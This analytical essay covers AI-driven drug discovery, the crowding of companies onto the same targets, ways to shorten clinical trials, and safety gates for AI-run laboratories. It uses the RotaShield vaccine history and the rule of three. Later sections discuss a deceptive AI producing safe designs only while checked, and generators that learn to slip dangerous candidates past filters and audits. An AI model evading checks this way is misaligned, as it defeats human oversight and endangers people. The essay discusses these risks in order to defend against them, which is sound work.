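*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the Phase IIa trial, whose results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 71 adults in China to one of four groups for 12 weeks: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day, or a placebo. Patients continued their usual treatment. The trial was designed mainly to assess safety, and patients generally tolerated the drug, with rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

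The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. It also reports that blood markers of scarring fell.

A gain is encouraging in a disease that normally gets steadily worse, but each group had only about 18 patients. By the formula, a comparison of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.94 standard deviations or more. The headline result also comes from one of three dose groups. Picking the best of several small groups tends to exaggerate its result, the same optimiser's curse that affects screening, although there was good reason to expect the largest effect from a high dose. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether patients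 live longer.

Phase III should answer much of this. IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy, reports that Insilico gave the drug to its first Phase III patient in September 2026, and that as of October the FDA had approved no drug discovered or designed by AI. The *Nature Medicine* paper also cautioned, according to a separate IntuitionLabs (2026) review, that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as others.

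### Is zasocitinib an AI drug?

By some definitions, an AI-discovered drug has already passed Phase III. The drug, zasocitinib, is a psoriasis pill that blocks a protein called TYK2. Nimbus developed it with the software company Schrödinger and sold it to Takeda, which announced in December 2025 that the pill had worked better than a placebo in two Phase III trials.

The dispute is over whether the method counts as AI. Schrödinger's software relies heavily on physics simulations of how tightly a molecule binds, which chemists used long before the current AI boom. People who call zasocitinib AI-discovered count as AI both these simulations and the machine learning used with them. IntuitionLabs evidently does not, since it calls rentosertib the most advanced case, and neither does Santoro, who wrote in 2026 that AI-designed drugs were only then reaching Phase III.

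Kazimi expects the industry to go on arguing about labels such as "AI-designed" and "computational", and thinks the real measure is whether the tools move the right molecules forward. The label also matters less than the drug's target for judging what AI adds. Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, which researchers already knew was a workable target because a rival TYK2 drug had won FDA approval in 2022. Its success is therefore good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but little evidence of whether AI can choose a new target, which trials of rentosertib are testing.

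### The pile-up

The venture capitalist Bruce Booth argued in October 2026 that if AI makes it easier to design molecules but not to choose targets, many companies may end up designing molecules for the same few targets. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Booth counted more than 100 drug programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets, and more than 30 for each of at least 30 targets. Booth argues that AI models steer companies towards well-known biology because the models work best where there is plenty of data.

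He expects companies to compete for safety-testing laboratories, manufacturing capacity and trial patients, and many of the drugs to lose out to existing treatments. He thinks the industry's productivity will get worse for three to five years before it improves. As a precedent, he cites a 2001 report in which Lehman Brothers and McKinsey predicted that sequencing the human genome would flood companies with untested targets and so raise failure rates and costs.

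Competition for patients could become severe. Suppose 100 companies each run a 128-patient Phase II trial for the same disease, and the 40 that succeed each run a 512-patient Phase III trial. Together they need 33,280 patients. If 5,000 people with the disease volunteer each year, recruiting them all takes nearly seven years, although a company with no competitors could fill both its trials in a couple of months. The first drug to succeed may also become the standard treatment, and the rest will then have to be compared with it, which requires larger trials.

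Drugs aimed at the same target also tend to fail together. If a target has a 40% chance of being right and every molecule is well made, 100 drugs for it have a 60% chance of all failing. Developing one drug for each of 100 such targets would give about 40 successes, each against a different target. Popular targets usually have better odds than 40%, which is why companies choose them. But the hundredth drug for a target that works adds much less benefit for patients than the first drug for a new one.

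Pearlman, who works in the industry and writes about drug discovery, thinks the pile-up would happen even if companies spread out. He argues that ideas were never scarce and that the limit is finding out whether a drug helps patients, which AI has barely changed. He compares AI to a sports car stuck in a toll booth queue. liangchang, in *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*, adds that human genetics, the best source of reliable targets, is nearly exhausted. Drugs with genetic support are about two to three times as likely to succeed, according to The Century of Biology, so running short of such targets would make new drugs more likely to fail.

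Booth's count covers all drug programmes, not just those that used AI, so it doesn't show how much of the crowding AI has caused. Companies were crowding around fashionable targets long before AI. The Century of Biology quotes a founder who offered a promising drug to a large company and was told that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to test. Booth is mostly concerned about investors' returns, and he grants that patients may benefit from the competition, because the best of many drugs for one target may be better than the only drug for another.

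Scannell told Lubroth that when one part of the process becomes cheap, whoever controls the parts that are still scarce may earn more, while the system as a whole changes little. In drug development, that would favour the large companies that can run Phase III trials.

### Forecasts that trials would have to allow

*Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?* (Pearlman, 2026) quotes two AI company leaders who are optimistic about curing disease soon. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in April 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach "within the next decade or so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it would be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years.

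Faster discovery alone can't meet either forecast. Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to having a candidate ready for safety tests, work that used to take four to six years, according to Santoro. If a drug normally needs four years of discovery and eight of development, cutting discovery to 18 months shortens the total from 12 years to nine and a half. At the average pace of cancer trials, a drug that entered Phase I at the end of 2026 would finish Phase III in late 2037, after both forecast periods have ended.

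More effective drugs would partly solve the problem of slow trials. Most new drugs help only modestly, and trials have to be large to detect modest effects. If AI found a drug with an effect of a full standard deviation, the sample-size formula shows that 16 patients per group would be enough to establish that it worked, and a trial that small could fill quickly. Regulators would still want more than 32 patients to look for side effects, and nothing in the Phase II record so far suggests that AI is producing effects this large. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Dogum (2026), who edits a drug discovery magazine, is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases within ten years.

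### Making trials shorter

Reforms could also shorten trials. A 512-patient trial that recruits 20 people a month and follows each for a year takes about 38 months, about 26 to recruit everyone and another 12 to follow the last patient. The table shows how much time different reforms could save.

| Change | Months until the result |
|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| Recruit 40 patients a month | 25 |
| Measure a substitute outcome after three months | 29 |
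| Enrol only patients likely to respond | 25 |
| Stop early, once half the patients have finished | 25 |
| Recruit 40 a month and use the substitute outcome | 16 |

**Faster recruitment** shortens the first part of the trial but not the follow-up year. Companies can recruit at more hospitals, and AI can search medical records for suitable patients. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to help with recruitment only to a limited extent, because some communities distrust researchers and many patients live far from a trial site. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor whom Primack and Rychlewski interviewed, fears that AI will mostly speed up statistics and paperwork rather than the slow work of negotiating with hundreds of hospitals and enrolling patients at each. If several companies are recruiting from the same small group of patients, faster recruitment by one leaves fewer for the others.

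**Surrogate endpoints** are substitute outcomes that a trial can measure sooner, such as tumour size instead of survival. They are the only remedy in the table that shortens the wait for each patient's result. As proxy tests, they have the weaknesses described earlier and can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths, until a trial showed that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. Researchers must first run long trials to find out whether a surrogate predicts the outcomes patients care about, so new surrogates can only become available gradually.

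**Choosing likely responders** makes the effect larger. Suppose half of patients respond with an effect of 0.5 and the rest don't respond. The average effect is 0.25, which takes 512 patients to detect. If a blood test could pick out the responders, the trial would need only 128. Recruitment would slow to ten a month, because only half the volunteers would qualify, but the trial would still finish 13 months sooner. The result would apply only to people who pass the blood test, and somebody has to discover the test first. Santoro names this as one of the better uses of AI.

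Adaptive designs let researchers change a trial while it is running, according to rules set in advance. They can drop a dose that isn't working, stop early if the answer is clear, or go straight from Phase II to Phase III without the usual gap. Looking at the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive (five looks at the usual 5% threshold raise it to about 14%), so each look needs a stricter threshold. Stopping early also reduces enrollment less when outcomes take longer to measure. In the example, by the time half the patients have finished their year, the trial has enrolled nearly all 512.

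Several drugs can also share one placebo group. Five separate trials with 64 patients per group need 640 patients, while one trial with five drugs and a single placebo group needs 384. When many companies are developing drugs for the same target, a shared trial would need fewer patients and cost less, but the companies would have to agree to a trial in which their drugs might look worse than a competitor's.

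**Regulatory reform** can remove waiting that produces no evidence. The Century of Biology estimates that applying for FDA approval costs about $4.7 million and takes 12 to 18 months, and imagines cutting that to $300,000 and three months. It also imagines trials that cost a tenth as much, with surrogate endpoints making many of them five times faster, and asks whether approvals could then rise from about 50 a year to 500. The faster review alone would save nine to 15 months on every drug, as much as some of the changes in the table, without making any trial less informative.

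What is lost by making trials cheaper depends on which requirements regulators drop. Cutting duplicate paperwork loses nothing, but with a smaller safety database, doctors learn of some harms only after approval. Scannell, who lists regulatory caution among the causes of Eroom's law, also says that most people wouldn't want to return to 1950, when researchers could treat patients as experimental material.

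## What a safety gate can do when it cannot test everything

A computer can check a million false proofs without hurting anyone, because checking a proof has no effect on the outside world. An experiment does affect the world, so someone has to permit it before the evidence it would provide exists. In a clinical trial, for example, the first volunteers take a drug before anyone knows what it does in people. A gate that required proof of safety before every act would also block the experiments needed to get that proof.

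### Permission before evidence

US drug law accepts weaker evidence for smaller risks. Under federal regulations (eCFR), a company can't begin a human trial until its investigational new drug application (IND) is in effect. The application includes animal toxicology results, a trial plan, and a commitment to have a review board approve each study. How much information the FDA needs depends on how new the drug is, its known or suspected risks, and which phase the company wants to start. Results from the first few dozen volunteers then help justify giving the drug to hundreds of people.

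Robotic laboratories need a similar system on a smaller scale. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command to a laboratory can break equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard, whereas a false statement is merely undesirable. In *PUDA* (2026), a software system for such laboratories, an AI agent can choose from commands that people have reviewed, but it can't rewrite the code that controls the machines. The software can also wait for a person's approval before heating a reactor or using up a sample.

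In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tried out a gate of this kind on a real instrument. Their agent was looking for the best way to make a dye, using 28 small samples on one plate. A researcher had to switch on the agent's permission to act before it could use the instrument. The researcher also had to approve the goal, the measurement method, the number of measurements and the samples the agent could use before it could start the main series of measurements. The software refused 12 requests in the first 52 minutes, including one that the agent made before it had permission. Later the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher and submitted 13 samples.

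Anyone who can edit the records can get around the gate. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the maximum from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the change went directly into the records, bypassing the approval process. It did no damage in this case.

### Harmless and useful are separate claims

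Liu and colleagues' gate only had to keep the measurements within safe limits, not predict which sample would contain the most dye. Similarly, when the FDA reviews a Phase I plan, it concentrates on whether the trial is safe. In later phases, it also assesses whether the study is likely to produce good enough evidence for approval.

Checking for harm can take much less work than checking for usefulness when the experiment is small, contained and easy to undo. Each dye sample was 0.2 millilitres and started with about 0.2 milligrams of the main ingredient. A chemist with no idea which recipe would work could still be fairly sure that none would cause a serious accident. The same reasoning would fail for a substance that is dangerous in tiny amounts, or for a virus, which can multiply.

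Physical limits can also make an experiment safer without anyone predicting its result. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a controller that changes an AI system's commands as little as possible to keep equipment within a safe range. For a reactor with a temperature limit, a simple version of its rule is:

maximum heating rate = *γ* × (temperature limit − current temperature)

Here *γ* sets how cautious the controller is. Suppose the limit is 80 °C and *γ* is 0.1 per minute. At 70 °C the controller allows heating of up to 1 °C per minute, and at 79 °C only 0.1 °C per minute. If the AI system requests 3 °C per minute at 70 °C, the controller reduces the rate to 1 °C per minute. As long as the controller's model of the reactor is right, the reactor never passes 80 °C, whatever heating rate the AI system requests. If the chemicals release more heat than the model allows for, the cooling system may not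 keep up.

Checking for harm costs more than checking for usefulness when the harm is rare. An effective drug usually helps a good share of patients, so a trial with 128 people can detect a moderate benefit. A side effect that kills one patient in 10,000 would almost certainly not appear in that trial, yet it could kill 100 people if a million took the drug.

### The rule of three

Suppose a treatment harms a share *p* of the people who take it. If *n* people take it, the chance that none of them is harmed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a given rate of harm with 95% confidence, a trial needs enough people that a clean result would have at most a 5% chance of occurring at that rate. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives:

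highest plausible rate of harm ≈ 3/*n*

A trial in which 300 people take a drug without harm rules out rates of harm above about 1 in 100. Each tenfold reduction in the rate requires ten times as many people, so ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 people, all unharmed. Even at $10,000 per person, the price Yancopoulos recalled from 1988, that trial would cost $300 million.

The rule only covers harms that researchers would have noticed if they had occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and for how long. A one-year trial of any size can't detect a cancer that takes ten years to appear.

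The trials of RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, were too small to detect a rare side effect. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The FDA approved the vaccine in August 1998, but in about one in every 10,000 vaccinated infants it turned out to cause intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it.

*Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) reports that companies typically test a new vaccine on 5,000 to 10,000 people before approval. Even if all 10,000 received a vaccine with RotaShield's risk of intussusception, there would be a 37% chance that it caused no cases among them. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* reports that a few vaccinated infants in RotaShield's trials did have the condition, too few to be statistically significant, and that experts recommended watching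 for it after approval.

The next vaccine, RotaTeq, therefore needed a much bigger trial. According to Heyse and colleagues, the trial enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries and took four years. About half received the vaccine, which is close to the 30,000 that the rule of three suggests. The other half received a placebo, because some infants get intussusception without the vaccine. Even if the vaccine was harmless, the researchers expected about eight cases among the first 60,000 infants, so they had to compare the two groups rather than look for a trial with no cases.

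The trial also needed a way to stop early if the vaccine was dangerous. An independent board learned which group each affected infant belonged to and compared the running totals with limits set in advance. In simulations, a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk had at least an 85% chance of triggering a stop, while a harmless one had a 6% chance.

RotaTeq passed, as did its rival Rotarix after a trial of similar size. Yet *Childhood Intussusception* reports that later monitoring in some countries found one or two extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants vaccinated with either vaccine. At a rate of one in 100,000, a group of 35,000 vaccinated infants would have about a 70% chance of having no extra cases. Ruling out a risk that small would take about 300,000 vaccinated infants with no extra cases among them.

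### When the next candidate is different

The rule of three assumes that future cases resemble the ones already tested. Heyse and colleagues note that regulators asked for further studies of RotaTeq after its approval, because infants vaccinated in ordinary use might differ from those in the trial. The bound is also weaker for any subgroup. If 30,000 people take a drug safely but only 300 of them are over 80, the trial rules out a rate of harm above 1 in 100 for that age group, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the whole trial population.

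A clean safety record for one candidate is even weaker evidence about the safety of a different one. RotaShield and its successors were all live vaccines against rotavirus, yet their risks of intussusception seem to differ by a factor of five or more.

The same problem limits how far a laboratory can rely on an AI system's record. Suppose it fully tests 3,000 of a model's designs and finds none that are dangerous. It can then be fairly confident that no more than 0.1% of similar designs are dangerous, which still allows up to 1,000 in a million. If the company updates the model, or users start asking for a different kind of molecule, the old tests no longer support the 0.1% limit. They also can't rule out a deceptive AI system that produces safe designs while people are checking and dangerous ones later.

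### Can a proof cover the physical world?

A proof of safety would avoid these statistical limits because it would cover every case at once. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework that aims for something close to such a proof, using a mathematical model of the world.

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that such proofs hold only for the model. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had formally verified that its onboard software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that the craft would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson also asks how buyers could know that their machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects.

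His main point is correct, but it matters more for a new molecule in a human body than for a reactor, where engineers can measure how quickly it heats up and add a margin for error.

Ammann replies that a model can be useful without being exact. For example, predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 °C can be enough to show that a machine is safe. She calls this a sound overapproximation, meaning that the model includes everything that could happen, along with some things that couldn't. A gate that uses such a model will never pass a dangerous candidate (a false positive rate of zero), but it will block some harmless ones (a lower sensitivity).

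Ammann applies the idea to viruses. A gate could check whether any of a virus's proteins would let it into a human cell, instead of simulating a whole human body. If none would, the virus couldn't infect anyone. She acknowledges that this check would also block some helpful gene therapies, and that building the full system is beyond current capabilities. The check would also have to account for every way into a cell. If a biologist missed one, the model would be unsound, and the proof wouldn't reveal the mistake.

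Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, makes this objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that requiring a world model doesn't solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit" and somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He thinks that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

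Moving the work can still be worthwhile if one model serves many candidates. If engineers spend $1 million validating a reactor model and a laboratory uses the model for 100,000 experiments, the validation costs $10 per experiment. But a model of how the body responds to one family of molecules may be inaccurate for the next, and checking it requires more trials. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is therefore much stronger for new medicines than for laboratory equipment.

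Ammann also recommends monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a safer backup if its behaviour departs from the model. A sceptical commenter on her post, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, welcomes monitoring but argues that it would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring is a way to check that. Still, "guaranteed" seems a misleading name for a system that needs a backup.

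### What an approved list gives up

Steve Omohundro answers Hatfield-Dodds differently in a comment on Ammann's post. He writes that a biosafety board or similar body would draw up a list of approved DNA sequences, and the gate would stop a synthesis machine from making anything else. He says he and Tegmark never meant an automatic system to decide which sequences are safe.

Checking a sequence against a list is much narrower than what Tegmark and Omohundro described in 2023, which was AI systems that would refuse to produce biochemical designs unless these were "provably safe for humans". It is also far more practical. A computer can do the check in a fraction of a second, and the check requires no knowledge of biology and no trust in whoever placed the order. The hard problems are protecting the machine from tampering and deciding what belongs on the list.

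But the board still needs evidence for each entry, and for a new sequence that means experiments. The gate's check takes little work only because it doesn't assess anything new. There are about 10³⁰ possible DNA sequences of 50 letters, so even a list of a trillion approved ones would leave out almost all of them. Claude, for instance, designed 1,320 proteins from scratch. A strict list would have blocked the DNA needed to make all of them, including the 354 that bound their targets.

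The United States has chosen a different compromise. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that under a policy issued on 5 November 2026, federally funded researchers will have to use approved suppliers when they buy synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. These suppliers must verify customers' identities and screen orders for potentially dangerous sequences. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days.

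The policy has an approved list of suppliers, but not of sequences. An unfamiliar sequence can go ahead unless screening flags it, so researchers can still make new designs, but screening may miss a dangerous one. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that Congress would have to act to cover people without federal funding. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand.

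A laboratory can allow more novel candidates by listing permitted actions instead of permitted candidates. Liu and colleagues' agent could use only approved measurement methods, but nobody had to know beforehand what each sample contained. This works for experiments that are safe whatever their result, but it doesn't help once people start using a candidate outside the laboratory.

### One vaccine under four policies

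We can use RotaShield's history to compare four policies for a candidate that nobody has fully tested. Suppose an AI system designs a rotavirus vaccine that has passed small trials. It prevents 80% of rotavirus deaths but, unknown to anyone, causes one case of intussusception per 10,000 infants. In the country considering it, a million infants are born each year and rotavirus kills 2,000 of them. The vaccine could prevent 1,600 deaths a year and would cause about 100 cases of intussusception.

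- Block the untested: nobody outside a trial gets the vaccine until a four-year trial like RotaTeq's has finished.
- Approved list: doctors can use only vaccines already on the list, and this one isn't.
- Staged exposure: the country vaccinates 100 infants, then 1,000, then 10,000, then 100,000, and waits six months at each stage to look for harm.
- Release with monitoring and recall: every infant can have the vaccine immediately, and doctors report any problems.

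| Policy | Wait before general use | Cases of intussusception caused by the vaccine before general use, or in the first year after immediate release | Preventable deaths during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the untested | 4 years | 3 or 4, all in the trial | About 6,300 |
| Approved list | Until somebody adds the vaccine | None | 1,600 a year |
| Staged exposure | 2 years | About 11 | About 3,000 |
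| Release with monitoring and recall | None | About 100 | None |

Immediate release does best here, even if a quarter of the infants with intussusception die. But that depends on how many deaths the vaccine would prevent. In a richer country where rotavirus kills only ten of every million infants, the same vaccine would prevent eight deaths a year and still cause 100 cases of intussusception, so withdrawing it would be reasonable.

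RotaShield's manufacturer withdrew it from the US market in October 1999, but most rotavirus deaths were in poorer countries. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* estimates that rotavirus killed between 352,000 and 592,000 people a year worldwide before vaccination. New vaccines were licensed only after eight more years of research, according to *Rotavirus Vaccines*. If RotaShield had reached a tenth of the world's infants and prevented 80% of their rotavirus deaths, it would have saved roughly 28,000 to 47,000 lives a year. This estimate is optimistic because the vaccine might have worked less well in poorer countries, and intussusception is more dangerous where hospitals are far away.

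The comparison also changes if the hidden harm is worse. Suppose the vaccine injures one infant in 100. With immediate release, about 83,000 infants would receive it in the first month, and more than 800 of them would be injured. Under staged exposure, it would injure about one of the first 100 infants and about ten of the next 1,000. Ten cases of a rare condition among 1,000 infants would be unmistakable, and the country would stop the rollout.

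Staging therefore keeps injuries to around 11 in both examples, even though one vaccine is 100 times as dangerous as the other. Its weakness is that smaller risks are harder to notice. With the original vaccine, the stage with 100,000 infants would produce about ten extra cases on top of about 14 that would have happened anyway. If health officials raised the alarm at 21 cases, they would have roughly a three-in-four chance of catching the problem.

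India used a version of this policy for its own rotavirus vaccine, Rotavac, which it licensed in 2014 after trials too small to assess the risk of intussusception. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports that researchers monitored infants in three states during the early rollout and found no increased risk within 21 days of a dose.

Monitoring and recall worked fairly quickly for RotaShield. Doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception by July 1999, less than a year after approval, and vaccination stopped. But intussusception is easy to recognise, and most cases appeared within a week or two of a dose. A drug that slightly raised the risk of heart attacks would be much harder to catch, because so many people have heart attacks anyway. If AI systems led to many new drugs reaching the same patients at once, doctors would also struggle to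 tell which one had caused a problem.

Recall also works only for products that people can stop using. A company can withdraw a vaccine, although it can't undo injuries the vaccine has already caused. Nobody can reliably withdraw an engineered microbe that has spread through soil or between people. Staged exposure fails for such a microbe too, because the first stage may never end. For candidates like that, only the first two policies offer much protection, and any testing must happen in sealed facilities.

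### When the generator learns the filter

Every policy except the approved list usually starts with a cheap filter that decides which candidates go further. The filter becomes less reliable if the system that generates the candidates optimizes them to pass it.

Suppose a filter wrongly passes 1% of dangerous candidates. It will probably stop a single submission, but a generator that keeps submitting different dangerous candidates until one passes will need about 100 attempts on average, and has a 99% chance of succeeding within 500. These figures assume that the filter's mistakes are independent. If the generator learns from each rejection, it may need far fewer attempts.

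As with the optimiser's curse, searching for high scores also finds the filter's mistakes, even when nobody is trying to evade it. If a company trains a model to produce molecules that pass a toxicity filter, it rewards the model equally for safe molecules and for toxic ones that the filter misses. DNA screening faces a related problem. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* warns that people could use biological AI tools to evade it.

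A laboratory can make it harder for the generator to learn to get dangerous candidates through the gate by limiting the number of attempts, recording the failed ones and not telling the generator why a candidate failed. It should also audit a random sample of the candidates that pass by giving them the full test. By the rule of three, if 300 audits find nothing dangerous, probably no more than about 1% of the passing candidates are dangerous. The laboratory has to keep the audit results out of the generator's training, or the generator may learn to pass the audit too. Whenever the generator changes, the laboratory has to start the count again.

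Running 300 audits costs $60,000 at $200 a test, which many laboratories could afford. The same audits cost $3 million at $10,000 a test. If each audit required a 512-patient trial, a laboratory would need 153,600 patients.
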